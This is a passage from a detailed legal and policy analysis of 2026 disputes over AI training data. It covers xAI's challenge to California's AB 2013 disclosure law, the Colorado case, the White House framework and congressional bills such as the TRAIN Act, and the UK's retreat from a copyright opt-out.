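Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in Los Angeles refused the injunction. He held that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he faulted the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

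The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces Bernal's reasoning on speech. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. For example, someone who wants medical answers might check whether a model had trained on medical data. He saw nothing in the statute intended to change what Grok says. xAI had quoted a passage about biased data, but it came from a trade union federation's arguments for the bill, not from a legislator.

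He then applied intermediate scrutiny. He was tempted to use the more lenient *Zauderer* test but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely applied it outside misleading advertising. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win if evidence showed that such general summaries were of little use or that the law required more than necessary.

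xAI's vagueness claim did worse. Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" easily throughout its own complaint, and that a precise list of topics follows the phrase "high-level summary". He left some questions for later, including whether data used to "develop" a system means the same as data used to "train" it.

The ruling helps creators, but it is based on the interests of consumers. Jacqui Irwin, the legislator who wrote the bill, had also presented it as a way to compare products, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. If California accepts vague summaries, it will be harder to prove that they help anyone. But requiring the detailed summaries that would help creators most would also strengthen xAI's trade secret claim.

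### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Its opening brief in May called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. In September it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

California replied in July that the disclosures were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argued that xAI had not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. That is probably the state's best answer to the property claim, though xAI can respond that it does not know what it must publish until the state explains the standard.

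Several groups filed briefs supporting California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and organisations, compared the summaries to the list of ingredients on food. They argue that creators care whether developers pay artists for training data, and their brief is one of the few documents in the case to mention creators. The comparison fits the law as written, but it also shows the law's limits for a copyright owner, because a summary can name a general type of material without identifying its source.

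The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed another brief supporting California, which it summarises in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about a product. Support from a First Amendment group is useful to California because xAI presents itself as the defender of free speech.

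At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The statute is weak on this point because it describes its twelve topics as a minimum. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI. The trial court has paused its proceedings in the meantime, but developers still have to comply.

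The court's reasoning may matter more than which side wins. If the court found the law too vague, California could write a clearer one, but a ruling that all compelled disclosures of this kind need strict scrutiny would be far more damaging. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that such a ruling could undermine state laws on AI safety reporting in California, New York and Illinois. It would also threaten federal disclosure bills, because the First Amendment binds Congress too. Even if Congress passed the national transparency rule that creators want, courts could then strike it down.

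The court can uphold part of the law and block the rest. In November it let California require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). It could similarly let California ask whether a developer licensed its data but block questions about how the developer cleaned the data.

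The federal government does not appear to have taken a side. Popular AI, CAIDP and the Knight Institute mention no federal brief in their accounts of the appeal.

### What the executive order produced

The attorney general set up the task force on 9 January 2026, within the order's deadline. Under the Department of Justice memo, the attorney general or a designee would chair it, and its members would come from several offices, including the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office, which handles Supreme Court cases. The task force was to consult White House advisers about which state laws to challenge. The memo did not name any specific laws.

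The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* mentioned the deadline in late April but did not mention a published list. Without a list, the Federal Communications Commission did not have to start work on a federal disclosure standard, the order's most direct threat to AB 2013.

On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the suit that xAI had filed against Colorado on 9 April, and the court allowed it. According to Axios, this was the department's first intervention in a case challenging a state AI law. The department did not immediately tell Axios whether the move was connected with the Commerce review. Colorado's law was an unsurprising target, since it was the only state AI law that Trump's order had singled out.

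### The Colorado case

Colorado's law, SB24-205, covers AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions such as hiring, education and health care. Developers must use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which includes unlawful differences between groups in results as well as treatment. Companies that use these systems must assess their impact every year.

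Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) describes the Justice Department's argument, which rests entirely on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Suppose a hiring model recommends 30 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants, though nobody designed it to consider race. The department argues that Colorado could hold the developer liable based on those statistics alone, so the developer would have to adjust the model with race in mind to avoid liability. Because jobs are limited, improving one group's chances would reduce another's, so in the department's view the law compels companies to discriminate intentionally in order to prevent unintentional discrimination.

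The argument depends on reading Colorado's law broadly. The law requires reasonable care, not equal results, and its definition of discrimination covers only "unlawful" differences. A developer might be able to comply by testing its model and removing a criterion unrelated to the job, without setting a target for any group.

The department also objects to an exemption for AI used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", arguing that it authorises intentional discrimination without the justification the Constitution requires. In a Justice Department (2026) press release, Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon called laws like Colorado's a way to make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". But the exemption refers to expanding a pool of applicants, which could mean advertising a job more widely while still judging everyone who applies by the same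 standard.

xAI's own complaint went further. Besides equal protection and interstate commerce, it raised vagueness and free speech, including an objection to the law's disclosure duties. As of 1 May, the law was still due to take effect on 30 June unless a court blocked it.

Little of the federal government's case against Colorado could be reused against California. AB 2013 requires a description of training data and does not regulate how a model treats people of different races or sexes, so the equal protection argument does not apply. Colorado's law also imposes extensive disclosure duties, and the department could have supported xAI's free speech objection to them. It left those duties out of its complaint, which suggests that its objection, at least in April, was to anti-discrimination rules.

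Neither case is a federal challenge to a state law that protects creators. The main legal threat to AB 2013 so far has come from a private company, xAI, which could have made its constitutional arguments without any executive order. Neither suit concerns Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

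## The White House framework and the bills in Congress, 2026

A federal statute could remove dozens of state AI laws at once, while the suits against California and Colorado could each remove at most one. On 20 March 2026, the White House published its recommendations for such a statute. In them, the administration said it believes that training AI on copyrighted works is legal but would let the courts decide. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft bill under which unlicensed training would never be fair use. By early December, neither proposal had become law, and Democrats had won control of Congress.

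### What the framework recommends

Trump's December order had promised a national framework in which "copyrights are respected", without explaining what that meant for training. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is clearer. It advises Congress and binds nobody. One of its seven parts concerns creators, and makes four recommendations:

- Congress should do nothing that would affect how the courts decide whether training is fair use.
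- It should consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without antitrust liability, but should not address "when or whether such licensing is required".
- It should consider protecting people against the unauthorised distribution or commercial use of digital replicas of their voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, satire, news and other protected speech.
- It should keep watching the courts and consider whether creators need anything more.

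If Congress followed the first recommendation, it would pass neither the licensing requirement the campaign wanted nor the training exemption it had warned about in January. But inaction suited developers better than it suited the campaign, because the two judges who had ruled on training chatbots in 2025 had both found it to be fair use. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the administration to preserve developers' ability to learn from copyrighted material. The administration agreed with OpenAI in the framework but did not promise a statute. Although the administration wanted to leave the matter to the courts, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in September.

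The administration says training is lawful without distinguishing between books a developer bought and books it pirated. Pirating books cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. The protection the administration offers creators is against AI outputs that infringe their work. This would help a studio if an image generator reproduced stills from its films, but not a novelist whose books were used to train a chatbot that never quotes them.

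The framework asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It would spare generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. It would also spare zoning rules for data centres and a state's rules for its own use of AI. But states could not regulate AI development at all, because the White House considers it "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

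California's disclosure law, AB 2013, would probably not survive a statute written this way. It applies only to generative AI, so it is hard to call it a general law, and it deals entirely with the material developers use to build their models. California's best argument would be that the law protects consumers. A federal judge had reasoned similarly about two weeks earlier, when he refused to block the law because the summaries it requires could help people choose between products.

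Tennessee's ELVIS Act would be safer from federal preemption, because most of it applies to human impersonators as well as software. Its rule on voice-cloning tools is more vulnerable, because the framework also opposes penalising developers for what other people do with their models. The framework does not specify whether a federal law on digital replicas should replace state laws like Tennessee's.

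### Antitrust law and collective licensing

The recommendation on collective bargaining addresses an obstacle in antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to fix prices, and self-employed writers, photographers and composers count as competing businesses. A thousand illustrators who agreed to charge AI developers at least $5 a picture would be fixing prices, and if they all refused to license anything until a developer paid that much, they would be engaging in a boycott, which is usually illegal too. In 1990 the Supreme Court applied the rule to lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more.

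Employees have an antitrust exemption for union bargaining. The American Federation of Musicians can therefore negotiate with record labels for session players, but the Authors Guild cannot negotiate a common price for novelists.

Songwriters have a partial way around the problem. The collecting societies ASCAP and BMI sell radio stations and bars a blanket licence, which covers every song in a huge catalogue for one fee. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this was not automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because no songwriter could offer such a licence alone. Members can still make their own deals. In return, the two societies operate under court decrees, and a federal judge can set the fee if they and a customer disagree.

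A collecting society for AI training could copy this arrangement today, but it might have to defend itself in court for years, which small creators would struggle to afford. An exemption would remove that risk. If 50,000 illustrators own 200 pictures each and a developer would pay $2 a picture, each illustrator stands to earn $400, less than a lawyer would charge to read the contract. Together they would be negotiating over $20 million, so they could afford good lawyers and the developer would have a reason to deal with them.

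The effect of an exemption would depend on whether the illustrators could also refuse deals together. The framework mentions negotiating compensation but not withholding works, and a group that cannot refuse a deal has to accept roughly what the developer offers. Refusing would also achieve little if training is fair use, because developers could then use the works without a licence. The White House told Congress not to address whether a licence is needed, although a licence requirement would give sellers most of their bargaining power. An exemption alone would mainly help owners of material that developers cannot easily copy, such as private archives.

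The recommendation could also help the wrong sellers, because it isn't limited to small creators. If the three major record companies could set a joint price, smaller AI developers might not be able to afford music at all. Congress has considered a size limit before. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which never passed, would have let news publishers with fewer than 1,500 full-time employees bargain jointly with technology platforms.

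Collective licensing faces difficulties besides antitrust. The Congressional Research Service cites one scholar who thinks collecting societies, aggregators or compulsory licences could make a market in training data feasible, and another who doubts that collecting societies would be practical for AI. The second notes that large rights holders have already made their own deals. They have less need of an antitrust exemption, and a collecting society without their catalogues would have less to license.

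### Blackburn's draft

Sen. Marsha Blackburn, who had led the defeat of the moratorium in 2025, called her 2026 proposal the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026), she had been working on it with the White House and was running for governor of Tennessee at the time. Her stated aim, like the president's, was to replace a patchwork of state laws with one federal rulebook. In *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), her office promised to protect creators as well as children, conservatives and communities.

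*TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, states that copying or processing copyrighted works without permission to train, fine-tune or develop AI would not be fair use under the bill's central copyright provision. Judges would no longer weigh the four fair use factors in these cases, so it would not matter whether the training was transformative or whether anyone could measure the harm. Under this rule, the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* would not have needed evidence of market dilution.

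This is an unusually strict form of the licence-first rule the campaign wants. The summary makes no exception for universities or non-commercial research, which courts have often treated more leniently than commercial copying. Statutory damages are ordinarily at least $750 for each registered work, or $750 million for a developer that trained on a million registered books.

It is less clear whether that could apply to existing models. The Act would take effect 180 days after becoming law, which suggests a rule for future conduct. But the contents list of the draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, labels the provision a "clarification" of fair use. Courts are more willing to apply a clarification to past conduct than they are to apply a change in the law, so copyright owners with pending suits would have cited that label.

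| Campaign's demand | White House framework | Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Voluntary; courts decide whether the law requires it | Developers need permission to train |
| Enforcement | Protection against infringing outputs | Suits over training without a fair use defence, and subpoenas for training records |
| Right to refuse training | None, if courts find training fair | Yes, for the copyright owner |

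The right to refuse would not extend to writers and musicians who have signed their copyright away.

The draft also includes two bills that Blackburn had co-sponsored separately, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas and the TRAIN Act on training records. Roll Call (2026) reports that, under the draft, works that AI derives from existing ones would not qualify for the fair use defence or for copyright protection.

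Blackburn's draft bill would leave many state AI laws in place, although it is meant to end the patchwork. According to its summary, it would not preempt any generally applicable law that may address AI. The law firm Jones Walker describes the plan as displacing state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models and "largely" displacing those on digital replicas. California's AB 2013 is in neither category. Barnes & Thornburg also thought many state transparency laws might survive, and warned clients not to abandon their state compliance programmes. AB 2013 would therefore probably remain in force under the draft, although a developer could argue that a law about generative AI alone is not "generally applicable".

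The draft also fits the Human Artistry Campaign's May 2025 request that Congress establish federal protection before displacing state rules. The Authors Guild praised the draft for showing the urgency of "clear, enforceable rules" to protect human creators, in a statement that Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office published in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026).

Advocates of faster AI development strongly opposed the bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argued that its core provisions would irreparably undermine American technological leadership, and gave the fair use rule as an example. "Irreparably" seems too strong, since a later Congress could repeal the rule. The think tank made a better argument about the bill's tension with the White House framework. Blackburn's office presented her bill as carrying out the president's plan, but the two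 are incompatible on fair use. The law firm Alston & Bird also listed copyright among the notable differences, along with developers' liability and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields websites from suits over what their users post.

### How the TRAIN Act would work

The Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act, or TRAIN Act, is much narrower. It would let a copyright owner find out, without suing first, whether a developer had used a particular work. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced it in July 2025 with Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Adam Schiff. Madeleine Dean and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House in January 2026, as Giella reports.

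The U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. A copyright owner comes to believe in good faith that a developer trained a generative model on at least one of her works.
2. She files a proposed subpoena with the clerk of any federal district court. With it goes a sworn declaration of her belief, her purpose in asking, and her promise to use the answer only to protect her rights.
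3. The clerk checks that the papers are in order, then signs the subpoena.
4. She delivers it to the developer, which must promptly hand over copies of her works from the training material, or records that identify them with certainty.
5. She keeps the answer confidential unless she has permission to share it.
6. If the developer does not comply, a court will presume that it copied the work, unless the developer can prove otherwise. The usual penalties for ignoring a subpoena also apply.

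A court can punish an owner who makes a request in bad faith. The definition of a developer covers companies that fine-tune someone else's model or assemble the training data, but not people who only use a model non-commercially.

According to Sen. Peter Welch's office (2025), he borrowed the idea from internet piracy law. Record companies once used clerk-issued subpoenas to get the names of suspected file-sharers from internet providers. Chen, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, stresses that no judge reviews the request beforehand. That keeps the request cheap for a photographer, who currently has to file a lawsuit and survive the early motions before she can demand any records. She also generally has to register her pictures before she can sue, but the bill doesn't require registration before a request.

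The same feature worries anyone who has to answer the requests, because the owner needs only a "subjective" belief and does not have to show that the developer ever visited her website. The developer of a popular model might receive many thousands of subpoenas, and searching billions of images for one photographer's work is harder than looking up a customer's name. The bill does not make the owner pay for the search.

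In return, the developer reveals less to its competitors than under a detailed public disclosure law. An owner can ask only about her own works and has to keep the answer private. This addresses xAI's complaint about trade secrets much better than anything in AB 2013, at least for individual creators. A major label that asked about its entire catalogue could still learn a lot about a music model.

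The subpoena would also tell an illustrator what an AB 2013 summary cannot, namely whether the developer used her own drawings.

But the bill does not require developers to keep records, so a company that had deleted its training data might have nothing to hand over in response to a subpoena. It also does not require developers to disclose where they got a work. An owner who learned only that her novel was in the dataset would not know whether she had a piracy case like the one against Anthropic.

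The presumption is also limited because it covers only the copying. If the courts hold that training is fair use, the owner will get an accurate answer but no money. The Copyright Alliance nevertheless welcomed the bill in *Copyright in Congress* and complained of an "appalling lack of transparency" about scraped works. SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild have also endorsed the bill.

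### The other bills

Four other bills would regulate training data or digital replicas:

| Bill | Leading sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat), John Curtis (Republican) | Developers report the copyrighted works they trained on to the Copyright Office |
| COPIED Media Act | Maria Cantwell (Democrat), Marsha Blackburn (Republican) | Liability for training on works marked with information about their origin, unless the owner consents |
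| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | People can sue over the use of their copyrighted works or personal data without consent |
| NO FAKES Act | Chris Coons (Democrat), Marsha Blackburn (Republican) | A federal right to control digital replicas of one's voice and likeness |

The CLEAR Act would require developers to report the copyrighted works they train on, so owners wouldn't have to ask. IPWatchdog reports that owners could also sue developers who failed to report. Of the disclosure proposals, it is the most useful to owners who don't know which companies trained on their work, and the most burdensome for developers, who often don't know who owns a web page they have scraped.

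The COPIED Media Act would protect only owners who had marked their works, so it resembles an opt-out. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, introduced in July 2025, puts the burden on the developer instead. It came days after a Senate hearing at which the lawyer Maxwell Pritt accused AI companies of the "largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history". The thriller writer David Baldacci told the hearing that an AI system's imitations of his plots made him feel robbed of everything he had ever created. Copyright does not protect general plot ideas, so a right to refuse training would address his complaint better than a rule about outputs.

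The NO FAKES Act has the best prospects of the four, because the White House framework asks for a very similar law. Anyone who distributed an unauthorised digital replica of a person could be liable, and so could a platform that knew the person had not agreed. Websites would have to take replicas down after a notice. The bill would override state laws on digital replicas in films, songs and other expressive works, but the 2025 version spares claims that existed under state law at the start of that year. Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect in 2024, so singers there would keep its protection. The exception would not cover a state's first such law if it passed in 2026.

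None of these bills had become law by late November 2026. All of them lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Preemption from June to September

After the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025, the Institute for Law & AI expected that any new moratorium would have a realistic chance only if it came with substantive federal AI rules. The next attempts included such rules.

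On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a three-year override of state laws "related to AI development". The draft follows the White House's view of what states should not regulate, but adds a time limit. In exchange, leading developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

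AB 2013 would be in serious danger under such a law, because it applies to developers who build a model and requires them to disclose what they built it from. California could argue that AB 2013 regulates what companies tell the public, not how they develop AI, but developers would have the better argument unless Congress wrote in an exception for training-data disclosure. A company could also release several generations of models in the three years before it had to describe its data again. The audits would make up for that only if auditors had to examine the training data and publish what they found.

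State voice laws would be less exposed to preemption, because a singer who sues over a fake song is objecting to its release, regardless of who developed the software. An explicit exception for likeness laws would still be useful, since a claim against the maker of a cloning tool comes closer to regulating development. Federal copyright claims would continue as before.

The draft had little support outside the two offices that wrote it. House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reports, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) concluded that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise even with the White House pushing for it. This is because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate,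 unlike the budget bill that carried the 2025 moratorium.

By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a broader deal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government stop the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

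The effect on creators would depend on how that override defined a state AI law. If it covered only rules about dangerous models, AB 2013, California's disclosure law, could stay in force. If it covered any state law aimed at AI, California would lose AB 2013. A federal duty to build safe models would not replace that law, because a safe model can still be trained on unlicensed photographs.

### After the midterms

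Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Three days later, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the party would target AI systems and data centre construction.

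Voters probably did not give anyone a mandate on copyright. Trahan (2026), who co-wrote the June draft, believes they backed limits on AI, and argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Democrats cannot wait until the 2028 election to deliver those limits. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures, many of them about data centres. Hashim still expected the result to make strong federal legislation much more likely.

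Trump can veto anything the new Congress passes (Revell 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Even then, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto, and four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Londono (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*) sees the veto as a chance for light regulation that both sides can accept.

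By that test, a law on digital replicas seems the most likely to pass in 2027. It has sponsors in both parties, and the White House has asked for one. The TRAIN Act could plausibly follow. The framework does not mention disclosure of training data, and the bill's subpoenas would not change the test for fair use, so Trump could sign it without contradicting the advice to leave fair use to the courts. Developers would probably object, as OpenAI did when California considered a similar duty.

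The White House also supports an antitrust exemption, but none of the training-data bills that the Congressional Research Service lists would create one. Whoever drafts one would have to decide whether it should cover record companies as well as illustrators.

A ban on unlicensed training would be far harder to pass. It directly contradicts the framework, and if the president vetoed it, Republican supporters such as Blackburn and Hawley would have to vote against him to override the veto. Congress could also compromise on licensing, for example with a compulsory licence or an opt-out. Either would give the campaign less than it asked for, but would give creators more than they would have if the courts held that training is fair use.

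Preemption could return as part of a larger deal. As of early December, no federal statute displaced state AI laws, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described Democrats as more interested in restraining AI than in restraining the states. But Democrats need Trump's signature to pass national rules, and Trump needs Democratic votes to override state ones. Creators could get a national disclosure law out of such a deal, or lose California's in exchange for safety rules that do nothing for them.

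## The United Kingdom drops its opt-out proposal

The United Kingdom already has the rule that the American campaign wants: a company that trains an AI model there for commercial purposes generally needs a licence for the works it copies. In December 2024 the British government proposed letting companies train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner opted out. Musicians protested, the House of Lords rebelled, and only 3 percent of respondents to a public consultation supported the plan. On 18 March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out plan.

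### What UK law permits

British law has no equivalent of fair use. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lists specific exceptions, and anyone who copies a work outside them needs permission. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses two exceptions that developers have cited to justify training.

One exception, for text and data mining, dates from 2014 and lets people copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them and the research is non-commercial. A university linguist could use it to study a million novels, but it would not cover a company building a chatbot to sell. It is less clear what happens if a university trains a model and a company later sells it. The publisher RELX asked for guidance saying that the company would then need licences.

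The other exception covers temporary copies, such as those a web browser makes to display a page. These copies must be transient or incidental, an essential part of a technological process, and of no independent economic significance. A dataset that a developer stores for months would be unlikely to meet these conditions.

Copyright law applies where the copying happens, and the large AI companies told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States. The firms most likely to train in Britain are start-ups that take a foreign model and train it further on specialist material, such as legislation and case law. Because they are less able to move this work overseas, the licence rule restricts them more than it restricts large companies such as OpenAI.

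### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The picture agency Getty Images tested this gap in the law by suing Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim by the time Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided the case on 4 November 2025 in the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in the UK.

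Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* describes as aimed at later dealings in infringing goods. A typical target is a shop that imports pirated DVDs. An article made abroad can count as an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that nobody could have built Stable Diffusion in Britain without copying its photographs, so the model was an infringing copy even if it contained none of them.

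Smith agreed that a trained model could be an "article", even though it is software and not a physical object. But she held that an infringing copy has to contain or reproduce a copy of the work, and there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion did. According to Pinsent Masons, a developer can therefore avoid UK copyright law by training abroad, provided the finished model does not store the works.

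A model that has memorised a book might still infringe copyright. The Publishers Association told the government about a model that had reproduced text from a Harry Potter novel word for word. But a copyright owner would have to show that the model contained her work, which is difficult from outside the company. After the ruling, Getty urged governments to adopt stronger transparency rules, according to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*.

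A win for Getty would have closed only part of the gap. Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that Stable Diffusion's weights enter the UK only when somebody downloads them. People who use the web version send their requests to servers abroad, so nobody imports anything. Most people use chatbots the same way, and the secondary infringement rules would not apply to a chatbot hosted in California.

Smith allowed Getty to appeal. She said the meaning of "infringing copy" has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted in Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). Smith also had the court's order record that she had not ruled on primary infringement (Montagnon, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement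 findings*). The case therefore did not decide whether commercial training inside the UK is illegal, though the wording of the Act strongly suggests that it is.

### The consultation and its 11,520 responses

The government's consultation ran for ten weeks from 17 December 2024 and offered four options:

| Option | Rule for commercial training in the UK | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the law alone | Licence generally needed | 10% |
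| Strengthen copyright | Licence needed in every case | 81% |
| Broad exception | Allowed, with no opt-out | Lowest of the four |
| Exception with an opt-out | Allowed unless the owner objects | 3% |

The government preferred the last option, which resembled EU law and came with a promise of more transparency about training data. This opt-out was weaker than the one the American campaign later demanded.

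The 11,520 respondents chose to take part, and most came from the creative industries or shared their views, so the figures do not measure public opinion. Many sent template answers that organisations had circulated, and officials counted each one as a separate response. The 81 percent shows that creators were well organised and nearly united.

The two most popular options were also more similar than they appear. Many people who asked for stronger copyright were satisfied with the law itself and wanted developers to disclose their training data so that owners could enforce it. Both options kept the licence requirement, and 91 percent of respondents chose one of them.

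### Why creators rejected the opt-out

Creators thought that opting out would be too much work. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, illustrators and photographers among others, called it "significantly burdensome" for individuals and impossible for large numbers of works. According to one template answer, small creators would suffer most because they were the least likely to opt out. A film studio can pay someone to manage its opt-outs, but an illustrator with 3,000 drawings online would have to find out that she needed to opt out and then do it herself.

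They also doubted that the tools would work. Website owners can already publish a file called robots.txt that asks automated programs known as crawlers to stay away, but some crawlers hide their identity and ignore it. Respondents from the news media, whose articles are especially valuable to AI search tools, strongly doubted that developers would respect such requests.

Even a crawler that followed every refusal could still collect copies posted elsewhere without one. The illustrator can put a refusal on her own website, but she does not control a magazine that published her drawing or a fan who reposted it. Rights holders therefore wanted a refusal to apply to every copy of a work. Developers wanted to check for a refusal only once, where and when they collected the work. OpenAI warned that refusals arriving later would create a "cycle of verification, removal, and retraining".

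Both sides had good reasons. An opt-out tied to one web address does little to protect a song that also appears on many others. But a developer cannot easily remove that song from a model it has already trained.

Google supported a modified version of the plan and considered robots.txt a workable way to give owners "choice and control". Tech UK, a trade body, said some of its members regarded an opt-out system as the minimum Britain needed to stay competitive. Several other developers opposed the plan because they thought opting out could be made easy and expected so many owners to do it that too little material would remain.

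The plan's basic weakness was that its effect depended on how easy it was to opt out. If opting out were easy, the owners of the most valuable works would do it, and developers would still need licences for those works. But if it were hard, the result would be close to the broad exception that creators feared even more. The government could not predict which would happen, and neither outcome would have satisfied both sides.

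Some creators objected on principle. UK Music, which represents the music industry, argued that consent must be "obtained, never assumed". It also predicted that copyright owners would lose millions in licence fees because developers could often take their work for free.

The developers' best argument was that training would continue abroad. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, said developers would train on British works whether or not the copyright owners opted out, and Britain would only miss out on the economic benefit. Britain's refusal to grant an exception does have little effect on training in California. But this also weakens the case for an exception, because a company that can already train lawfully in California has little reason to move to Britain.

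### The fight in Parliament

On the last day of the consultation, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released an album of recordings of empty studios. Its track titles spelled out a demand that the government not "legalise music theft" to benefit AI companies. "Theft" was an accusation, as it was in the American slogan a year later, but the British musicians had a stronger legal basis for it because they were defending an existing licence requirement, while the Americans were asking for one that the courts had not recognised. Elton John and Paul McCartney also opposed the plan, and ALCS's *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026) describes both as star critics of the government.

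The Data (Use and Access) Bill, which mostly dealt with other matters, was going through Parliament at the same time. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords as an independent, proposed an amendment to it that would require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use. The Lords backed versions of the amendment several times in the first half of 2025, and each time the government used its majority in the elected House of Commons to remove it. The Lords, who usually give way in such disputes, did so in June.

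Creators did not win a disclosure law, but the government made a concession during the bill's passage. The Act gave it nine months to publish a report on copyright and AI and an economic impact assessment of its options, so ministers had to set out the evidence for the policy they preferred.

### What the government decided

When the report came out, an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". The government also declined to pursue the broad exception "at this time", and it did not adopt the proposal to strengthen copyright. Because it adopted none of these changes, the licence requirement remained in place.

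The government postponed most of the other questions:

| Subject | Government position in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of training data | Develop best practice with industry, watch the rules in other countries, perhaps legislate later |
| Licensing | Leave the market alone for now |
| Enforcement | Look for barriers and consider how to reduce them |
| Models trained abroad | No change to copyright law for now |
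| Digital replicas | Explore options, including a new right over voice or likeness |

More than 90 percent of online respondents thought developers should disclose their sources, but they disagreed about how much detail to require. The News Media Association wanted file names and digital identifiers for individual works. The Startup Coalition replied that identifying every work accurately would need human checking, which small companies could not afford. One item may contain several works with different owners, and much online material has no reliable record of who owns it.

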